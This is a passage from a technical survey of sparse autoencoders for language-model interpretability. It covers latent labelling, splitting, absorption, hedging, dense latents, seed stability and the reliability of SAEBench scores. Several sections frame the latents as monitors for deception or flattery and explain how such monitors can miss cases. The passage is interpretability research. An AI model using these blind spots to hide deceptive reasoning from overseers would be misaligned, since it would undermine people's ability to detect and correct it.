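Most comparisons of methods therefore use dictionaries at least a hundred times smaller than the largest ones, and their results may not carry over to the largest. Open dictionaries are now available for larger models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, so an equally good dictionary for a current frontier model would presumably have to be larger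 than theirs.

### Labelling latents with a language model

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so researchers have language models write the labels. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had developed at OpenAI for neurons:

1. Collect pieces of text on which the latent is active, with its value at each token.
2. Ask a language model to describe in words what the latent responds to.
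3. Give the model only this description and other pieces of text, and ask it to predict the latent's value at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This is the label's score.

They printed the results for the first five latents in one dictionary, an arbitrary selection. GPT-4's label "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and its label for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. The highest score, 0.57, went to a label describing a latent that mixes several things: it responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The label for legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than a label with no predictive value. The score therefore measures how well a description predicts the latent, and is only weak evidence of whether the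 latent stands for one property.

The choice of test text strongly affects the score. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" receives a high score. Suppose the test has four tokens, and the latent's value is 10 on the "stop" in "don't stop" and 0 on the other three. If those three are unrelated words, the label predicts all four values correctly and the correlation is 1. If two of them are the "stop" in "bus stop" and "full stop", the label wrongly predicts 10 for both, and the correlation falls to 0.33. A fair test therefore needs unseen text that includes near misses, as with the "flattery" latent earlier.

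Published scores don't always come from testing labels on new text. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored labels for their JumpReLU SAEs, Gemini Flash predicted activation values on the same passages it had used to write the labels, though without seeing the true values. An SAE with random weights also scored clearly above zero on average, though much lower than the trained SAEs. Such scores can still help compare SAEs, but they overstate how well a label would work on new text.

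Splitting the score into precision and recall is more useful for a monitor. Precision is the share of the label's predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the label predicts. In the bus-stop example, recall is 100% and precision is 33%. Measuring precision with a large language model takes a lot of computation, because it requires checking many texts on which the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues used a method that takes less computation and describes a latent by short token patterns with wildcards. One of their examples had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56%, so its predictions were nearly always right but missed almost half of the latent's activations. Patterns this simple can't describe an abstract property such as deception.

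Some latents are easier to describe by what they do to the output than by what activates them. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. Their labelling procedure shows a language model only the text that activates a latent, so it would miss this effect.

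## Checking a dictionary for faults and for stability

A dictionary's latents can divide the model's features in the wrong places even when its reconstruction error is low and its labels are sensible. Some faults arise because they lower the training loss, so longer training doesn't remove them. Others vary with the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values, so finding them requires training the SAE again with a different seed.

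### Splitting

Splitting spreads one concept over several latents. A small dictionary may have one latent for refusals, while a larger one has separate latents for refusing weapons questions, drug questions and so on. This happens for the same reason as the three-latent code in the weapons example, because activating one specific latent is sparser than activating a refusal latent and a topic latent together.

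Suppose half of a model's refusals concern weapons, and a researcher finds the latent for those refusals and labels it "refusal". A monitor built on that latent misses the other half. Ablating it is also misleading, because when a concept is split across several latents, removing one can understate how much the model relies on the concept, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

One way to check whether a concept is split across several latents is to train a probe for it on one latent, then on two, then on five. If the accuracy rises steeply, the concept is probably split, and the monitor can use the whole group of latents. A smaller dictionary would have less splitting but also less room for rare concepts.

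### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent is inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers, and the specific latent represents the general feature in those cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues take the term from a paper by Chanin and colleagues. For example, a latent for words that start with S might be active on "sun" and "snake" but not on "short", because the dictionary also has a latent for the word "short" that carries the information about the first letter too.

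The arithmetic is simple. Let every word starting with S add the direction (1, 0) to the activation, and let the word "short" also add (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), and two codes reconstruct it exactly:

| Code for "short" | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Active latents | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1, with direction (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
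| Absorbed | 0 | 1.41, with direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

The absorbed code has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty is L1 or a fixed amount per active latent. In a TopK SAE, it leaves room for another latent that can reduce the reconstruction error. This benefit recurs every time the word appears, and the general latent works as before on all other S-words.

A linear encoder can easily produce this gap. If the general latent's encoder direction is (1, −1), its value is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Its decoder direction is still (1, 0), and its most active examples are all words starting with S, so neither reveals that "short" is missing.

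Comparing the latent with a probe for "starts with S" trained directly on the activations does reveal the gap. A researcher can list the words on which the probe is positive but the latent is inactive, then look for another latent that is active on those words and whose direction overlaps with the probe's. In the example, the overlap is 0.71.

A monitor that relies on a general "deception" latent could miss the most frequent cases, because a common form of deception is more likely than a rare one to have its own latent, which may activate in place of the general one. An inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the property is absent. Absorption also makes ablation less precise, since ablating the absorbing latent removes the general property along with the specific one. The main remedy so far is Matryoshka training.

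### Hedging

In hedging, an SAE merges correlated features into one latent when its dictionary has too few latents to represent them separately. Suppose feature A is rare, and feature B occurs only with A, in half of the cases where A occurs. The activation is (1, 0) for A alone and (1, 1) for both. The SAE has one latent for the two features, and the latent's encoder and decoder use the same direction.

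If that direction is A's, (1, 0), the latent reconstructs A perfectly but always misses B, and the average squared error is 0.5. If it is tilted 32 degrees towards B, to (0.85, 0.53), the error falls to 0.19. Training therefore produces the tilted direction, even though the model stores A and B at right angles. Steering with this latent would also add some of B. If A and B were rare and independent, they would hardly ever occur together, and mixing them would not reduce the error.

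A larger dictionary has room for a second latent, but that latent may represent A and B together instead of B alone. The latent for A then doesn't fire when both are present. So the same data can lead to hedging in a small dictionary and absorption in a larger one. Matryoshka training is also prone to hedging, because its first part is itself a small dictionary. A practical check is to train SAEs of several sizes and see whether a latent's direction changes as the dictionary grows. In the example, the cosine between the hedged direction and the correct one is 0.85.

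### Latents that are active on most tokens

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that it is a mistake to train away dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents look like a failure of sparsity, and some researchers have tried to remove them, for example with the entropy penalty of the binary autoencoder described earlier.

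Researchers tested whether dense latents are merely an artifact of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

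This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, since an SAE that always produced some would have produced them again. It doesn't show that each one represents a single property. For that, Sun and colleagues looked at what the latents do, and they found several kinds:

- *Position latents* follow the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. This information is relevant to every token, so it makes sense for the model to store it all the time.
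- *Alphabet latents*, near the end of the model, raise or lower the probability of tokens with a given first letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.
- *Nullspace latents* lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Ablating one pair of them made the model's predictions more certain. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers held the model's final normalisation step fixed, which suggests that the model uses these directions to regulate its confidence.
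- *Context-binding latents* seem to stand for different things in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The last kind is hard to label. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked another language model which latent's examples each continuation resembled. When the examples came from the same text, 2% to 5% of the judgements were "unclear", compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. They can't rule out that these latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning. Either way, a label written from one set of texts may not fit another.

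Dense latents also tend to come in antipodal pairs, two latents with nearly opposite directions. An ordinary SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can lie on either side of an average, such as position in a sentence. One or the other may then be active on nearly every token. With an L0 of 40, ten such pairs would make up a quarter of the active latents. If Sun and colleagues are right, penalising dense latents only moves this information into other latents or into the reconstruction error. Identifying the pairs and treating each as one signed latent would be better.

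### Features that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a line. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Engels and colleagues that describes circles for the days of the week. Suppose a model spaces the seven days evenly around a circle, in order, so that neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Adding days is then a rotation, and Sunday is next to Monday.

An SAE can represent this circle in two ways. With four latents, one each for right, left, up and down, it can reconstruct every day, but it usually needs two active latents to do so, and no latent stands for Tuesday. With seven latents, one per day, only one is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours this solution. Each of the seven is easy to label, but a researcher reading the labels sees seven unrelated latents and no sign that the model treats the days as a cycle.

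Editing such latents can have odd results. For example, if Monday is at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), setting both latents to 0.5 gives (0.39, 0.49), which is Tuesday at 62% of its normal strength.

Latents that are never active together but whose directions lie close to one plane may be pieces of a circle. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the directions of neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. Plotting the activations in that plane shows whether they form a circle. Lamsiyah and colleagues also mention SAEs designed to represent a concept by a subspace, but somebody still has to decide which latents belong together, or how many dimensions a concept may have.

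### Training the same SAE again

These faults all concern a single dictionary, but a second training run might produce a different one. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. The resulting dictionaries sometimes overlapped by as little as 30%, according to Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. With so little overlap, a researcher who searches one dictionary for signs of deception is looking at many latents that another run would not produce, and may miss others that it would.

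Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure consistency with the mean correlation coefficient, which was also used to test Sparse Shift Autoencoders, but here they compute it by matching the latents of two dictionaries and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs trained on language model activations scored about 0.80. When scores were higher, the automatic labels were also more similar across runs.

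The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If 30% of latents matched perfectly and the other 70% had a cosine of 0.71 with their partners, the average cosine would be 0.80. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of 45 degrees, and few people would call two latents that far apart the same. So anyone who reports an average should also report how many matches are close.

Song and colleagues used synthetic data to study why runs differ. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, and an SAE with the right number of latents and active latents, TopK reached a score of 0.97 against the true features. An ordinary SAE peaked at 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. The number of latents turned out to matter in both directions:

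| Latents | True features | Agreement with true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the SAE found nearly all the features, but several latents could match the same feature, and different runs learned different latents. Unstable latents can therefore still be correct. In the second row, the SAE had too few latents for the features, which is probably closer to the situation in a large language model.

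They also adapt a theorem that any two TopK SAEs learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if three conditions hold. Reconstruction must be almost perfect, the encoder must recover every sparse code from that code's reconstruction, and the data must contain a particular set of examples. For $n$ latents with $k$ active, that set has $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ members. This is 940,800 for the toy SAE, which did well with only 50,000 examples, and more than $10^{194}$ for 4,096 latents with 40 active. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about language models, and Song and colleagues treat the 0.80 as an empirical finding.

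Consistency across seeds also doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so a "starts with S" latent could fail to fire on the same tokens in every run.

Leask and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a canonical set of latents exists. Such a set would be unique, complete and atomic (no latent could be broken down further). When they doubled the size of a dictionary, as described earlier, the larger one both added concepts and redescribed old ones, which is evidence against a canonical set. Nothing identifies one dictionary size as correct, so a researcher can choose a size that suits the task but shouldn't treat the resulting list of latents as a complete inventory of what the model represents.

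### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Even if two runs did produce the same dictionary, they could use it differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability across runs in terms of both the dictionary and the codes. Two SAEs are trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, after reordering the latents and flipping signs where necessary,

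$$\|D - D'\| \le \epsilon_D \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - z'\| \le \epsilon_z$$

for practically every activation, where $D$ and $D'$ are the dictionaries and $z$ and $z'$ the codes. The definition doesn't say how small the two tolerances must be, so identifiability is a matter of degree. Unlike recovery of the true features, though, anyone can measure it on a real model by training twice.

Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same latents activate. For some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs every activation equally well but activates different latents. One example is a dictionary with four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions at strength 1, and also the sum of the last two at strength 0.75. Both codes have two active latents and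 no error. One SAE could use the first pair and another the second, and comparing their dictionaries would not reveal this.

The dictionary in the proof is an extreme case because all its directions lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. With 40 active latents and a 768-dimensional activation, such a dictionary would leave 728 dimensions unused. The theorem proves that the problem can occur, but experiments are needed to test whether it occurs in practice.

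Older work on sparse coding rules out such ambiguity with the restricted isometry property, which requires the reconstruction to have about the same length as the code, whichever few latents are active. The directions (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45) violate it badly, because the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2 but its reconstruction has a squared length of only 0.21. A large change in the code can thus leave the activation almost unchanged, so a small error in the activation can lead to a very different code.

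Checking this for every possible combination of latents is infeasible in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations drawn from the data, each consisting of the latents active on at least one of two observed activations. They prove that two SAEs that meet this approximate condition have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if the reconstruction error is low and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero. After the paper was accepted, they found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak while writing the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They replaced it with a stronger assumption.

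Their model changes a TopK SAE in up to three ways:

1. It keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so latents can be negative and one latent can replace an antipodal pair. This variant is called AbsTopK.
2. It adds a penalty on overlap among the directions that compete to represent the same activation. AbsTopK with this penalty is the identifiable SAE, or iSAE.
3. It replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. The full model is called iSAE-ME.

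On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the full model was almost perfectly stable. Its code overlap, the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, was 0.997, compared with 0.11 for TopK. AbsTopK alone had a dictionary similarity of 0.94 but a code overlap of 0.49. A slower, more thorough algorithm raised code overlap to 0.91 using the same dictionaries, so the simple encoder was limiting the overlap.

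The results on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents of which 40 were active, are less tidy:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The TopK dictionaries were about as consistent as those of Song and colleagues, but a code overlap of 0.40 means that two runs agreed on only about 23 of the 40 active latents. AbsTopK raised this to about 31, the largest gain in the table, and the overlap penalty reversed part of that gain. The full model reconstructed best but was the least stable. On this model, no variant achieved both the lower error and the improved stability claimed in the paper's abstract. Allowing negative latents looks worthwhile if stability matters more than reconstruction. The evidence for the other two changes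 comes mostly from synthetic data.

### Sensitivity to the number of active latents

The synthetic experiment mentioned at the start comes from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026). A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with $K = 20$ but only 23.4% with $K = 50$, with nothing else changed. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the data had 128 equally common features in 42 dimensions. Half of the samples combined 3 features and half combined 20. The SAE had 8,192 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. Recovery had already fallen to 24.2% with $K = 30$.

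The collapse begins once $K$ exceeds the largest number of features in any sample. A likely reason is that any 42 independent directions can reconstruct any activation in 42 dimensions, whether or not they are the true feature directions. With 50 active latents, the SAE can therefore reconstruct activations without finding the features, and with 30 it can nearly do so.

This doesn't mean that 50 is too many for a language model. In Gemma 2 2B, 50 active latents are about 2% of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions, whereas here they outnumber the dimensions. Some features in text are also far more common than others. Even in synthetic data, the outcome depends on the set-up. In the preprint version of their paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) used 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, with 3 features per sample. They describe TopK's recovery as on par with that of their own method, which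 found nearly all the features.

The warning about $K$ does carry over. A wrong $K$ can ruin recovery without raising the reconstruction error, since more active latents generally reduce that error. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a related theoretical conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

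Chen and colleagues' own method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target for how often its latents should be active, instead of fixing $K$. It lowers the bias of any latent that exceeds its group's target. In the experiment with 128 features, each feature was present in about 9% of samples. The method recovered all of them when the targets ranged from 0.1% to 50%, but only 3.9% when the highest target was 1%. The researcher still has to guess the range of targets, but a wide range is easier to get right than a single value of $K$. Chen and colleagues also report that, on two small language models, their method gives clearly better agreement between seeds than TopK does. A researcher who stays with TopK can train SAEs with several values of $K$ and be wary of any latent that appears with only one of them.

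## Measuring disentanglement in a language model's latents

DCI and the mutual information gap measure a code against a full list of factors, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers instead choose a few properties they can label, such as a text's language or a person's profession, and test how well the latents separate them. The usual collection of tests is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Its measures use different definitions of disentanglement, so an SAE can score well on one and badly on another.

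### Reading a property from a few latents

Sparse probing measures how few latents it takes to recognise a property. To score an SAE on French, for example, a researcher encodes texts in French and other languages, then picks the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between the two groups. The researcher trains a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, usually for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5.

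High accuracy with one latent is close to completeness in the DCI framework, but it is weaker evidence that the latent represents only French. A latent that is also active on legal documents would predict French perfectly if the test set contained no legal documents.

The original sparse probing test in SAEBench uses five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 classification tasks and tunes the classifier more carefully. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran both versions on two public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. When the classifier used one latent, the SAE with about 16,000 latents scored 0.756 on the original version and the SAE with about 65,000 scored 0.722, but both scored 0.763 on sae-probes. The larger SAE's lower score on the original version could reflect splitting, since a larger dictionary can spread a concept over more latents, but it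 may instead come from the choice of datasets.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests the interventional definition, under which changing a latent should change only one factor. Its data are facts about entities, such as a city's country, language and continent. To test whether an SAE separates country from language, a researcher takes these steps:

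1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris and encode the activation at the token "Paris".
2. Encode the activation for "Tokyo" in the same way.
3. Train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo's code into Paris's.
4. Decode the edited code, put the result back into the model and let it continue.

After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The cause score measures how often the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the language stays the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. If the country changes on 80 of 100 prompts and the language stays the same on 60 of 100, the cause score is 0.8, the isolation score is 0.6 and the disentanglement score is 0.7.

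An average of 0.5 is little evidence of disentanglement, because edits that separate nothing can reach it. Copying every latent from Tokyo would ideally give a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, while copying none gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1.

The isolation score also doesn't account for one factor causing another. If a model inferred a city's language from its country, correctly editing the country would also change the language, which would lower the score.

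Huang and colleagues tried five families of methods on Llama 2 7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search, which uses labels to find a part of the activation that carries one attribute. They also found that some attributes were more entangled than others.

### Removing latents and testing a probe

Two other measures in SAEBench record how ablating latents affects a probe. Both derive from SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted cues from a classifier.

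Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher trains it to recognise doctors on data in which all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman. The probe can then use gender instead of profession. The researcher ablates the $N$ latents most associated with gender, usually ten, and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is the share of lost accuracy that this restores:

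$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy of the biased probe}}{\text{accuracy of an unbiased probe} - \text{accuracy of the biased probe}}.$$

Suppose the biased probe is 65% accurate, an unbiased one is 95% accurate, and the ablation raises the biased probe's accuracy to 71%. The score is then (0.71 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65) = 0.2. Real SAEs achieve about the same score, and the larger Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.174.

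Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes of the same kind, such as four professions, and a probe for each. For example, the researcher finds the $N$ latents whose ablation most damages the nurse probe and removes them. If the nurse probe loses 6 percentage points of accuracy and the other three lose 2 on average, the score is the difference, 0.04.

Both measures test whether the latents for one property are free of information about other properties, which is disentanglement in the narrow DCI sense. Both use a probe's accuracy as the outcome, so neither tests whether the language model's own output changes.

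### Scores for automatic labels

The label score in SAEBench applies the labelling procedure described earlier to 1,000 random latents, but the language model predicts only whether an unseen passage activates the latent, not how strongly. The score is the share of correct predictions. It roughly measures whether each latent is monosemantic, or at least whether one description fits it. It can't show whether several latents share a concept, because each latent is tested separately.

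The mix of test passages makes the labels look more reliable than they would be in use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested each label on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. A label that is right for 90% of each group scores 0.9. Suppose the latent is active on 1% of ordinary passages. The label would then correctly select 0.9% of all passages and wrongly select another 9.9%, so only about 8% of the selected passages would activate the latent. The near misses discussed earlier would lower that share further.

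### A dictionary built with labels as a yardstick

None of these scores has an obvious target value, so it isn't clear whether 0.7 is good or whether any dictionary could reach 0.9. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) supplies a target by using labels to build a dictionary and comparing SAEs with it.

The evaluation uses a task that researchers had already studied in detail in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found which attention heads solve this task and that they rely on three attributes: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The labelled dictionary has a direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for Mary as the recipient is the average activation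 over prompts where she is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts. To change the recipient to Anna, one subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's.

They make the same edit with an SAE by removing one latent and adding another. They count it as accurate if the model then predicts the same next word as it does when given the real activation from a prompt about Anna. The SAE's latents don't have to match the three attributes for this to work.

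Accuracy alone does not show that an SAE has separated the three attributes. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of them would also allow perfect edits, because swapping one latent would replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

By both criteria, SAEs with the L1 penalty did much worse than the labelled dictionary, while Gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. But these SAEs had favourable conditions, because Makelov and colleagues trained them on the task's own sentences and gave the TopK SAEs three active latents, one for each attribute. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse than those trained on the task.

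The method is hard to use as a measure in safety work because someone must know which attributes the model uses before making the comparison. This was possible for sentences built from a template, but nobody can yet list the attributes behind a deceptive answer.

### How large a gap has to be

Researchers mostly use SAEBench to compare SAE designs, and the gaps between designs are often small. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its measures. He first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the choice of test examples. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between the scores was noise.

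The last column of this table gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
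| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |

Suppose a new design scores 0.194 on SCR with ten latents removed, and the old one scores 0.174. The standard deviation between runs is 0.008. A difference between two scores varies by $\sqrt2$ times as much, and because the standard deviation comes from only five runs, the 95% threshold is 2.78 of those units:

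$$2.78 \times \sqrt2 \times 0.008 \approx 0.031.$$

The gap of 0.02 is below the threshold, so one run of each SAE can't show that the new design is better. Averaging three runs of each would lower the threshold to about 0.018, which the gap would just exceed. (Chanin gives a lower threshold for three runs, but it doesn't follow from his formula.) For TPP with ten latents removed, one run is close to useless, because the threshold is about 0.04 and the score itself is only 0.025.

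Scores also vary between training runs, and repeating the evaluation doesn't remove that variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training seeds each. On SCR with ten latents removed, a different variant scored best for each seed. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants: four based on how well the SAE reconstructs activations, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and the RAVEL average. The different scores also gave nearly unrelated rankings of the variants, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.44 for four SAEs that Chanin had deliberately made very different. A small improvement on one of the noisier scores, from one training run, is therefore very weak evidence that a method is better.

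### Scores that get worse with training

A measure of SAE quality should generally rise during training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them as they trained. Most measures improved, but SCR and TPP often fell. With 50 or more latents removed, both fell for all four SAEs. Even with the standard ten removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, which would suggest that training was harming them.

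He then tested three of the measures on artificial activations, where the true features are known. SynthSAEBench-16k, which he built with Garriga-Alonso, generates these activations from 16,384 feature directions. Some features are far more common than others, and about two-thirds of them form trees in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for only the most common quarter of the features. He ranked the SAEs by how closely their directions matched the true ones and compared this ranking with their ranking on each measure.

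| Measure | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 1 / 4 / 16 latents | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP, 10 / 100 / 500 latents removed | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 / 100 / 500 latents removed | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

TPP at its standard setting had no relation to SAE quality. SCR tracked quality reasonably well with ten latents removed, but with 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin also included a perfect dictionary made from the true features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even with ten latents removed. This is probably because a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted property in one or two latents, so removing ten also removes information that the probe needs. If so, SCR penalises SAEs for concentrating a property in a few latents, which sparse probing rewards.

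Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and the evidence supports him. They are also the two measures on which Baker and Li's variational SAE beat the ordinary one, so that result is weak evidence that the variational SAE is better.

Of the measures tested, sae-probes held up best. It had low noise, rose during training and distinguished different designs better than any other measure except reconstruction error. The evidence that it tracks true quality is indirect, because the synthetic test used simpler probes. In that test, accuracy with 16 latents was also close to its ceiling, above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check RAVEL or the label score this way because they need real text or a real model.

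### Measures that ignore the decoder

Another of Chanin's checks exposes a gap in sae-probes. He shuffled the decoder directions of the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent was active on the same texts as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. He also made a version with all its weights random and the same average number of active latents.

| | sae-probes, 5 latents | Label score | RAVEL average |
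|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder directions shuffled | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE for steering, because setting the "French" latent then adds an unrelated direction. But sae-probes and the label score don't change, because they depend only on when latents are active. Anyone who wants to steer with an SAE should therefore also report RAVEL. For a monitor, which only reads latents, sae-probes is the more relevant score.

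The completely random SAE in the last row provides a floor. It reaches 0.745 on sae-probes, although guessing would give about 0.5, because with thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any property by chance. The trained SAE's 0.881 is therefore less impressive than it looks, but still well above the random SAE's score.

### Random baselines for trained SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues make the stronger claim that partly random SAEs do about as well as trained ones. They first tested SAEs on their own synthetic data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave every SAE the right number of latents and the right L0. In the more realistic version, the most common feature was active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

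All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in that version. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

High explained variance is easier to reach on this data than it seems, because the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all feature activity. An SAE can reconstruct most of the data from those features and approximate the rest with directions that need not match the true features.

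Unequal frequencies are only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, the three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (a cosine above 0.8). TopK found 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

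They then trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents for every dimension. Alongside each, they trained three baselines:

- *Frozen Decoder*: the decoder directions are random and never change.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- *Frozen Encoder*: the encoder directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

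The paper's summary gives 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on the label score, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Those figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma show:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
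| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The score of 0.69 is from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly on RAVEL, and the 0.73 is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is weaker on sparse probing. No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Over all layers and designs, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. They were better in all 30 on explained variance, but the synthetic test showed that this measure is insufficient.

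RAVEL also provides little information outside layer 12. At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.51 and its baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAE averaged 0.53 and its baselines 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, so in these cases none of the SAEs, trained or not, edited with much success.

### How random the baselines are

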